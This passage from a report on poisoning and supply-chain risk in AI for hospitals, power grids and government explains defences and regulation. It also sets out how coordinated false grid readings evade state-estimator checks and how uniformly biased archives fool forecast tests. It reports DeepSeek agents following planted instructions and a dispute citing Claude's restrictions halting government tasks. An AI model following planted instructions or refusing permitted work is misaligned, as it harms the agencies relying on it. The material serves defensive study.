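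A model that reads X-rays is therefore a device, but a program that shows a doctor the drugs a published guideline recommends, along with the reasons, probably isn't. Billing and scheduling programs aren't devices either, nor is a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use, even if doctors ask it medical questions. A language model poisoned with false vaccine claims could therefore reach a hospital without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

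Sepsis alerts show how the boundary of what counts as a medical device can shift. In 2022, four years after Epic released its first sepsis model, FDA guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some tools that give a doctor a single recommendation. A hospital should ask whether the FDA has authorised a tool for the planned use and, if not, why the vendor thinks authorisation isn't needed.

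Three other FDA measures affect AI devices:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined change control plan | Lets a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application | In law since December 2022; final guidance for AI devices issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025 |
| Cybersecurity duties | Require makers of connected devices to find and fix vulnerabilities and supply an SBOM | In force since March 2023; final guidance revised in June 2025 |
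| Guidance on AI-enabled devices | Recommends what to tell the FDA about data, testing, performance in patient groups and monitoring | Draft published in January 2025; not binding |

A change control plan describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, it might allow the manufacturer to retrain a model for a new scanner as long as accuracy doesn't fall. A hospital could then receive a different model without a new FDA review. The hospital should ask for the plan and repeat its own tests after each change, because the manufacturer's tests may not include the hospital's patients.

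The cybersecurity duties help a hospital find a vulnerable software library, but the SBOM doesn't have to list training data, so the hospital still needs an AIBOM. The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does discuss data poisoning, but buyers should check for a final version before citing it in a contract. Abtahi and colleagues point out that regulators rarely require manufacturers to test how well a model withstands deliberate attacks.

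### European rules and sector guidance

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Its device rules generally require an independent body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a tool that does not need FDA review may still need approval in Europe.

The EU's AI Act treats most such software as high-risk. It requires manufacturers to control the quality of their training data and protect against data poisoning. Hospitals must assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs for at least six months. Like the FDA, the Act allows changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed at the start. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. A month later, it proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act's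 direct requirements. The Act is more explicit about poisoning than binding US law, but a hospital should check which duties and dates now apply before relying on them.

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gaps. The US Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, which represents more than 400 healthcare organisations, named model poisoning as a threat in guidance published in November 2025. In its work on third-party AI, the group calls for hospitals to track the tools they buy and vet them using standard procedures. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on governance, local checks and monitoring in September 2025. An executive order of June 2026 promised rural hospitals better access to cybersecurity tools but, as Tamang points out, did not mention data poisoning.

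### Accepting a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that finds bleeding in head scans and moves those scans to the front of the queue. Radiologists will still read every scan. The FDA has authorised the model, and the vendor says it catches 95% of bleeds. Before testing begins, the hospital decides that the model must catch at least 90% of bleeds overall and on each of the hospital's three scanners.

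The hospital collects 400 scans with a bleed and 1,600 without, all from the past year and from different patients. Two radiologists label each scan without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. The model catches 367 of the 400 bleeds:

| Group | Bleeds | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 400 | 367 | 91.8% |
| Scanner A | 200 | 190 | 95.0% |
| Scanner B | 140 | 132 | 94.3% |
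| Scanner C (emergency department) | 60 | 45 | 75.0% |
| Under 40 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Aged 40 to 64 | 148 | 137 | 92.6% |
| Aged 65 or over | 240 | 218 | 90.8% |

The overall result passes, but scanner C fails. Its sample contains only 60 bleeds, so the true share could be anywhere from 63% to 84%, but even 84% is too low. Scanner C is older and produces thicker image slices, and the vendor confirms that the model's training data contained few such scans. The hospital excludes scanner C until the vendor supplies a version of the model that passes.

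The perfect result for patients under 40 is much less informative. The model caught all 12 bleeds in this group, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. The hospital records this uncertainty and collects more cases.

The model also flags 8% of the scans without a bleed. Bleeds make up 20% of the test set but only 4% of the hospital's routine scans. On 1,000 routine scans from scanners A and B, the model would catch about 38 of 40 bleeds and raise about 77 false alarms. Roughly two in three alerts would be false, which the radiologists accept because a false alarm only changes the order of the queue.

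To check for triggers like Tamang's white square, the testers also remove the labels and markings from the edges of 200 scans, run the scans through the model again, and investigate any change in its answers. This could expose a trigger in the hospital's usual markings, but not one hidden elsewhere.

The hospital then runs a silent trial for eight weeks. The model processes live scans, but the staff treating the patients don't see its answers. A separate radiologist reviews disagreements between the model and the staff every day, so that a bleed the staff missed doesn't go untreated until the trial ends. Of 4,800 scans, 150 never reach the model because the night shift saves them under a different name. The test on old scans could not have revealed this problem. The hospital fixes it and extends the trial by two weeks to confirm that every scan reaches the model.

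The hospital has also agreed a stopping rule with the radiologists. They count bleeds in blocks of 50 and switch the model off as soon as it has missed seven in any one block. If the model's true miss rate is 5%, the rule will stop it by mistake in about 1% of blocks. If the rate rises to 25%, as it did on scanner C, the rule has a 98% chance of stopping the model within one block. At 15%, the chance is only 64%, so a moderate decline could take several blocks to detect.

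Some events stop the model immediately: an unannounced version change, several missed bleeds with something in common, or more than 1% of a day's scans failing to reach it. The radiologist on duty can switch the model off without asking a manager, and the department then goes back to reading scans in order of medical priority. Before restarting the model, the hospital has to find the cause and repeat the local test, including the results for each scanner.

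## Energy: forecasts, sensor data and control systems

A hospital can switch off a triage model and read its scans in the order they arrive, but a power grid can't pause while staff investigate, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Engineers therefore built automatic protection into grids long before anyone added AI. The harm a compromised model can do depends largely on whether that protection sits between the model and the equipment.

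### Forecasts, advice and direct control

Grid staff use a demand forecaster's figures to schedule which power stations will run the next day. If the forecast is too low, they schedule too little power, but they can usually see hours before the peak that demand is exceeding the forecast. They can then use spare capacity held in reserve, start fast gas turbines or buy power from neighbouring grids.

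Models that detect faults often have a protective relay as backup. The relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if they pass set limits. It doesn't use the model's output, so it still disconnects an ordinary short circuit that the model misses. But a broken line lying on dry ground may draw too little current for a relay to detect. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists the use of neural networks to detect these faults as an emerging application. If such a model fails, it may have no relay as backup, and the live wire could start a fire.

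Other models advise control-room staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give ERCOT's operators recommendations in real time. A bad recommendation affects equipment only if someone follows it, and staff can first check its effect on power flows with a conventional calculation. A missed warning is harder to catch, because operators who rely on a model to warn them about overloaded lines may not look for an overload that it misses.

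A model that controls equipment directly can act without human approval. The *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) describes a hypothetical example. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid reliability standards. In the example, poisoned data makes an automatic system move transformers' tap changers, which adjust voltage in steps, back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power. Fixed limits on the voltage and on the number of steps per hour would prevent much of this, as long as they run outside the model.

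Limits on each device are less effective when one model controls many devices. If 20,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each switch from charging to discharging at the same time, net demand on the grid drops by 200 megawatts (MW), even though every battery stays within its own limits.

Relays also protect equipment rather than customers. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to other lines and can overload them too.

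### Experiments on demand forecasts

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied past demand figures by random factors and trained four kinds of forecasting model on the altered data. They then compared a full year of each model's forecasts with actual demand. Support vector regression, a method that gives large errors relatively little weight, was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary regression. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the changes were large.

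Random changes are a fairly crude attack. If an attacker lowers a random 30% of the records by 10%, the average falls by about 3%, but the altered records stand out, so a filter may find them. Lowering every record by 3% has the same effect on the average and creates no outliers.

An attacker may be able to distort a load forecast without access to the training data. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered only the temperatures that a forecasting model received from an online weather service. They could push the forecast up or down without knowing how the model worked, and in their simulations the errors raised costs and forced the operator to cut off some demand. A utility can defend against this by comparing temperatures from two weather services and rejecting those that differ too much.

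Both studies were simulations. They show that forecasts can be moved, but say little about whether control-room staff would notice in time.

### Checking readings against physical laws

The power entering a substation equals the power leaving it, apart from small losses, and the flow on each line depends on the voltages at its two ends. Readings from different places should therefore be consistent with each other. Control centres use software called a state estimator to find the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings, and to flag any readings that don't fit.

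Suppose three identical lines join substations A, B and C in a triangle. A power station at A supplies customers at B and C, and losses are negligible. Because the lines are identical, the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C must equal the flow from A to C.

| Reading (MW) | True value | One false reading | Coordinated false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from A to B | 200 | 200 | 200 |
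| Flow from A to C | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Flow from B to C | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Generation at A | 500 | 500 | 560 |
| Customers' use at B | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Customers' use at C | 400 | 400 | 520 |

With one false reading, B seems to receive 200 MW but to use and send on 260 MW, so the software raises an alarm. The coordinated readings satisfy every physical law, so the software accepts them. Operators would believe C was using 520 MW and might cut off customers to relieve a line that wasn't overloaded. An attacker could also lower the readings to hide a real overload.

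Liu, Ning and Reiter proved the general result in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). In a simplified description of a grid, the readings *z* are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *x* is the unknown condition of the grid (the voltage angles), *H* describes how the network turns it into readings, and *e* is measurement error. The software calculates a best fit, *x̂*, and checks how far the readings are from it, *z* − *Hx̂*. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, for any *c*, the best fit moves to *x̂* + *c*. The new mismatch is

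(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is exactly what it was before. The team demonstrated such attacks in simulations of five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 nodes.

Real control centres use more exact equations, so changes calculated from the simplified ones don't cancel perfectly. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this mismatch would expose an attack. Using real control-centre software on a 40-node test network, they shifted one line's reading by 150 MW without setting off an alarm. This is stronger evidence than a purely mathematical simulation, though the network was still a model.

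The attack takes a lot of access and knowledge. In the triangle, the attacker has to alter five of the six readings and know how the lines connect. The utility can block the attack by securing two well-chosen readings, such as the flows from A to B and from A to C, because those two values determine all the others. The same principle applies to a large grid, which needs many more secure readings because it has many more unknowns.

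NERC warns that readings from substations often cross telecommunications companies' networks in old formats with no encryption or integrity check. Its standard for protecting such data, CIP-012, covers only links between control centres. A utility that feeds these readings to an AI model should therefore not assume the data is authentic just because the state estimator flags no errors.

### Events in the field

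Attackers have used false readings to help damage equipment. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to staff at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it interfered with the centrifuges. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers by taking over operators' computers and opening circuit breakers, without needing to falsify any data.

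Bad data also contributed to the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected about 50 million people and involved no attack. A regional coordinator's state estimator stopped producing valid results because it lacked the correct status of a line. An employee fixed the problem but forgot to switch the estimator's automatic runs back on. Alarm software at one utility also failed that afternoon, and operators there didn't realise how many lines they were losing.

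These events are evidence that an ordinary mistake, as well as an attack, can leave operators without accurate information about their equipment. None of the events involved a poisoned AI model.

### The operational-technology principles

CISA and its partners wrote voluntary guidance for operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the equipment needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies advise owners to consider established tools before choosing a newer, more complex AI system.

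**Vendors.** Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, so a utility may acquire a model without intending to. The agencies want contracts to specify the AI features, and want vendors to supply a software bill of materials (SBOM) and say where any model is hosted. Owners should also ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. If a grid controller depends on the vendor's cloud, a telecommunications fault during a storm could disable it.

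**Data.** Owners should control who can read or change training data, starting with network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic. An attacker could use those records to work out *H* in the equations above. The agencies also point out that a voltage or pressure reading may matter only briefly, but a model trained on it can retain the information much longer. Collecting readings from many sites in one place makes training easier but gives attackers a more useful target.

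**Human oversight.** According to the agencies, equipment and control rooms typically use predictive models, while business systems typically use large language models (LLMs). They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If a model only recommends changes, engineers can review them through their existing approval procedure. The agencies are more cautious about models that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They suggest training staff to check a model against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

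Safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model. Owners should test the model on separate equipment, then on real hardware that isn't in service, and only then in production.

This is sound advice, but the agencies give few numbers that an auditor could check. Nobody can approve a control decision made in less than a second, so fixed limits and independent relays protect fast controls better than a person watching a screen. The agencies concede that AI may not meet the sector's safety standards, and that international AI standards are mostly designed for ordinary IT.

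### What CIP-013 requires

North American utilities also have binding rules. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the supply-chain standard CIP-013 in its *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018). Utilities covered by the standard must write and follow a plan for managing suppliers' cybersecurity risks, and a senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

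The standard has no separate requirements for AI, but several of its general ones apply to a model that a utility installs in a covered system:

| What the plan must address | Use for an AI model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from installing a vendor's products or changing vendors | Reviewing the model before buying it | Poisoned training data, if the utility doesn't ask about it |
| Vendors' notices of security incidents, and a joint response | Learning that somebody has tampered with a release | Drift, which isn't a security incident |
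| Disclosure of known vulnerabilities | Finding flaws in the software that runs the model | A backdoor nobody has discovered |
| Integrity and authenticity of software and patches | Checking hashes and signatures | Poisoning before the vendor signed the file |
| Vendors' remote and on-site access | Controlling who can update the model | Changes to a model on the vendor's own machines |

The standard doesn't require a utility to renegotiate existing contracts, and auditors don't hold the utility responsible for a vendor that breaks its promises. A utility can therefore comply and still know little about how a model was trained.

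CIP-013 also covers only systems with a medium or high potential impact on the grid. A device counts as part of such a system only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that operates equipment from a large control centre would probably qualify. A tool that advises operators may qualify if they depend on it in real time, but a day-ahead forecaster on the office network probably wouldn't. NERC says most operational technology on the grid is now in low-impact or unregulated categories, so much of the equipment that AI might control is also outside the standard.

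A companion standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to record the software, open network ports and security patches on covered systems, and to authorise changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change a model's behaviour without changing any of these recorded items. Ampyx sells advice on these standards, but the warning is correct, and a utility can track such changes by also recording the model's version and hash.

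### Hosted models and the position in 2026

CIP rules make it difficult for large utilities to use hosted models for grid control. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that no rule bans the cloud outright. But in January 2026, the consultant Alrich wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that large utilities couldn't run grid control systems there without risking a finding of non-compliance. They can still use hosted models for forecasts or office work, but CIP-013 usually won't apply to those uses.

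This may change. NERC's roadmap recommended raising its cloud services project from medium to high priority. By April, NERC had proposed a parallel "100-series" of standards that would suit cloud and third-party services better, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

CIP-013 is also changing. In March, FERC approved 11 revised standards, including CIP-013-3, mainly to accommodate virtual machines (FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026)). Another revision, CIP-013-4, is meant to close gaps that FERC (2025) identified in how utilities find and respond to supply-chain risks, and in the protection of other devices on the same secure networks. NERC has until about March 2027 to submit it. It was still a draft in July, according to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*. Neither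 gap is specifically about AI, so utilities shouldn't wait for the new version before asking vendors about training data.

NERC treats attacks on AI as a lesser danger to the grid. Its 2026 roadmap ranked attacks on AI tools 21st of 22 security risks, with supply-chain compromise first. On five-point scales, NERC scored attacks on AI tools 2.25 for likelihood and 3.33 for impact, compared with 4 and 4.67 for supply-chain compromise. Its 2024 white paper on real-time operations presented AI as an aid to operators, who remain responsible for the grid.

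The low rank is reasonable while few utilities let AI control equipment, but NERC cautions that the scores are imprecise and based on judgement. A compromised model from a vendor could also fall under either heading. NERC matched only one of the extra controls it considered to the AI risk: better incident response plans, which help after an attack but don't prevent one.

### European rules

The European Union's NIS2 directive covers energy companies' networks more broadly than CIP-013 does, so it can apply to forecasting software on an office computer. Companies must manage their suppliers' security, give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law. A separate EU code for cross-border electricity, in force since June 2024, adds risk assessments and supply-chain controls for companies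 whose failure could disrupt power flows between countries.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, including protection against data poisoning, also cover AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A model that keeps a transformer within safe limits could qualify, but an ordinary demand-forecasting model probably wouldn't. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission has proposed a delay that would postpone them to as late as December 2027. Utilities in both Europe and North America will probably have to set their own tests for forecasting models.

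### Retraining a demand forecaster

Suppose a utility has a daily peak demand of 10,000 MW and retrains its day-ahead forecasting model every month. The model's errors at the peak have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200 MW. The utility keeps 600 MW in reserve for forecast errors and another 1,000 MW in case its largest power station fails.

Someone then lowers every figure in the archive of past demand by 3%. The retrained model forecasts 9,700 MW for a day that will need 10,000 MW, so the utility schedules 300 MW too little. Covering that shortfall uses half the reserve for forecast errors before anything unusual happens.

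With the old model, demand exceeded the forecast by more than 600 MW on about 0.13% of days, or once every two years. With the biased model, an ordinary error of 300 MW is enough to use up the reserve, and this happens on about 6.7% of days, or once every 15 days. The other 1,000 MW can still cover the difference, but if the largest station fails on one of those days, the utility will have to find more power quickly or cut off some customers.

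Several common checks would miss the fault. A forecast of 9,700 MW is plausible, so it passes a range check. A test on held-out records from the same archive also looks normal, because the values used to score the forecasts are 3% too low as well. Comparing hashes reveals the change only if the utility recorded them before somebody altered the archive.

The most useful check is the average signed error, which records whether each forecast was too high or too low. The utility runs the new model alongside the old one for four weeks and compares both with live demand readings. If errors on different days are independent, an unbiased model's average error should be within about 75 MW of zero 95% of the time. The biased model's forecasts will be too low by an average of close to 300 MW. The utility could reject any model whose average error is more than 100 MW in either direction. Errors often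 persist through a heatwave, so the utility may need a longer trial in summer.

This check fails if the live customer meters also read 3% low, because the forecasts will match the false readings. The utility then has to compare the meters with the power entering the grid. Suppose power stations and imports supply 10,300 MW, customers use 10,000 MW and the lines lose 300 MW. If the meters report only 9,700 MW, losses will appear to have doubled to 600 MW. This exposes the fault unless somebody has altered the generation and import readings too.

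The utility should keep using the old model while it looks for the cause, which may be a real rise in demand. A new data centre that draws a constant 300 MW would produce the same error at the peak as a 3% fault in the data. The utility can tell the two apart by checking the forecast at night, when demand is 6,000 MW. The data centre would make that forecast 300 MW too low, whereas the data fault would make it only 180 MW too low.

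## Government: procurement, foreign models and continuity of supply

Public agencies have to give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals because a person refused benefits usually cannot apply elsewhere, as someone refused by a bank can. If a caseworker followed a model's recommendation and nobody recorded which version of the model produced it, the agency may be unable to defend the decision or find other people affected by the same fault.

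Governments also face more patient attackers. A criminal who plants a backdoor in a bank's model needs it to make money, whereas a hostile state can leave one unused for years and trigger it in a crisis. Monitoring that detects a problem only after many wrong answers is of little use against such a backdoor.

Some public agencies run models on classified networks, which have no connection to the internet. The supplier hands over a copy of the model and then can't access it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or see what users type. This protects the agency from interference by its supplier, but it also prevents the supplier from noticing a fault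 and warning the agency.

Unlike a small hospital, a government buys enough to set terms with its suppliers. US agencies now have detailed rules for setting those terms, but few of the rules are about tampering.

### US rules for buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, has issued three final memoranda on AI that apply to most federal agencies. The first, M-25-21 (April 2025), covers how agencies use AI and sets its strictest rules for high-impact systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and stop using any system that doesn't comply (National Law Review). An agency can waive these requirements but must report and publish the waiver (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines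 for Federal Agencies*). The duties fall on the agency, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to help meet them.

The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), deals with that contract and has applied to new purchases since autumn 2025. It covers performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor, and it bars suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's private data without consent. It doesn't require suppliers to prove that their own training data is sound.

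OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, asks suppliers of large language models for more evidence. OMB wrote it to keep political bias out of these models, but some of the documents it covers are also useful for checking integrity. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies have to request an acceptable use policy, information such as model, system or data cards, guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. They may also ask about pretraining and later training, test results, controls on the model's output and changes other companies have made. OMB advises against demanding the model's weights. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

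Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum also has large exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists national security systems and models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences. The memorandum therefore does not require an agency that downloads an open-weight model to obtain documents about the model's training, and there may be no contract covering that training either.

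Cloud services also need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which is in force. An independent assessor checks the provider's access controls, encryption, patching and similar measures. The assessor doesn't search a model's training data for poisoned examples or its weights for backdoors, so authorisation is much better evidence about the machines that run the model than about the model itself.

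NIST is working on two documents that could fill some of the gap. One, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is an "initial preliminary draft", and comments closed on 30 January 2026. Farmer and Abutouq point out in *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* that an initial public draft has to come next, so a final version may take some time. NIST's web page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments as under review.

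The other document is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. The overlays could matter more than the profile, because federal agencies already have to use that catalogue. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* announced that an update on them would be given at a workshop in January 2026. Contract drafters should check the status of either document before citing it as a finished standard.

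| Document | Status | What a supplier must show about data and models |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (use) | Final | Nothing directly; the agency has to test high-impact systems |
| M-25-22 (procurement) | Final | Whatever the contract requires for monitoring and for moving to another supplier |
| M-26-04 (language models) | Final | A use policy and model, system or data cards; more about training and tests if the agency asks |
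| FedRAMP | In force | An independent assessment of the cloud service, but not of training data or hidden behaviour |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; voluntary | Nothing |
| NIST's control overlays | In development | Nothing yet |

The United Kingdom's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary but deals with tampering more directly. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share and record the web address and collection date of public training data. An American agency could require both in its contracts, since nothing in the OMB memoranda prevents it.

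The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, so its rules on data poisoning will cover them too. The Act will require public bodies to assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The delay proposed for the energy duties would also apply to these.

### Tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also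 repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so buyers should repeat the tests that matter to them. An agency that processes letters from the public should worry most about planted instructions, because anyone can put them in a letter. The jailbreak result matters less if only the agency's own caseworkers use the system.

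In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported tests of whether politically sensitive wording in a prompt could act like a trigger, making DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, combined each with 121 variations in the description of who the code was for, and ran every combination five times. Without politically sensitive wording, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, even though its visible reasoning sometimes included a complete plan for the code.

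Each variation had 250 runs, so 27.2% is about 68 flawed programs, with a margin of error of at least five or six percentage points. With 121 variations, a few would also look bad by chance. By the formula for accuracy checks, an agency would need about 410 separate tasks with each wording to confirm a rise from 19% to 27%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the refusals.

Neither study found deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires models to follow the government's political line, and training a model to avoid certain groups may have made its code for them worse as a side effect. An earlier CrowdStrike test, which the *Washington Post* reported in September 2025, fits this explanation. The share of flawed code rose from 22.8% to 42.1% when the prompt said that Islamic State would use the code,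 even though Islamic State is not a particular target of Chinese censorship.

Evidence of sabotage would look different. It might be the same exploitable flaw in the model's code each time a particular ministry's name appeared, or poisoned examples in the training data. Failing to find such evidence doesn't rule out sabotage. Insecure code is also a problem whatever the cause, and an agency shouldn't use the model for work that involves a region whose name makes the code worse.

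An agency could still reasonably run an open-weight model on its own machines, even one from China. When Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, one concern was where users' data would go, and a local copy sends nothing to DeepSeek. The agency can also freeze and scan its copy, and keep using it if the developer shuts down. But bias and weak security in the weights come with the download. When CrowdStrike tested the raw model outside DeepSeek's own service, the model still refused some requests.

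Agencies have options besides Chinese weights and American hosted services. Olmo 3, for example, is American, runs locally and has public training data. Whichever model an agency prefers, it should ask contractors which base model they used, because a product with an American name may be a fine-tuned Chinese model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may exclude a model for reasons other than its origin, such as a dispute over terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that came to forbid lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.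 On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252, a law concerning sabotage by an "adversary", and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

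The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might stop its software from working. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could change the model's weights and guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. In court, the government shifted its emphasis from the risk that Anthropic might interfere with a model already in use to the risk that it might poison a later version.

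On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted the government's position on the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, with or without a bad motive, and that the Pentagon can't avoid new versions by using models "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports from the opinion that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped government tasks more than once.

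Anthropic argues that it openly refused two contract terms and that the government punished it for criticising policy. It says that it has no access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, that the two limits exist only in the contract and that the Pentagon tests each version before use. It also told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the operation in question. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco largely agreed. She found that the government had retaliated unlawfully and had no basis for expecting sabotage. She also noted that, the day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts.

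The Pentagon's worry about later versions is technically sound, because testing can't rule out a backdoor that a developer has deliberately hidden. Lin observed that the government's records didn't explain why testing each version would be inadequate. Any supplier could hide such a backdoor, so the risk is a reason to limit what any one model can do, but weak evidence that Anthropic was more dangerous than its rivals. Neither ruling rests on evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model. A model that refuses a task during an operation is a real problem for a military, but mainly one of availability.

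The two rulings had mixed results for Anthropic. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic and several agencies' orders to stop using its products, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). It does not appear to have decided yet.

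### Planning for the loss of a model

Trump's announcement gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Claude, but many civilian agencies acted almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency with an AIBOM and a tested alternative could have done both beforehand.

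The Pentagon's own move took longer. In March, it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September, just after that period ended, Michael estimated that about 90% of its classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. If the Pentagon needed more than six months with the Secretary's full attention, a smaller agency shouldn't assume it can replace a deeply embedded model in a few weeks.

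A government can also remove a model that its own agencies want to keep. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, and access began to return the next day.

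Customers could not have foreseen this by checking hashes or signatures or by testing for backdoors. The usual advice to keep a second supplier also offers less protection if both suppliers are American, because one export order could cover several American companies at once. This is a particular risk for governments outside the US, which have no say in US export decisions. A local open-weight model, even a less capable one, is a useful last resort if the agency has tested it on its actual work.

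### Accepting a benefits assistant

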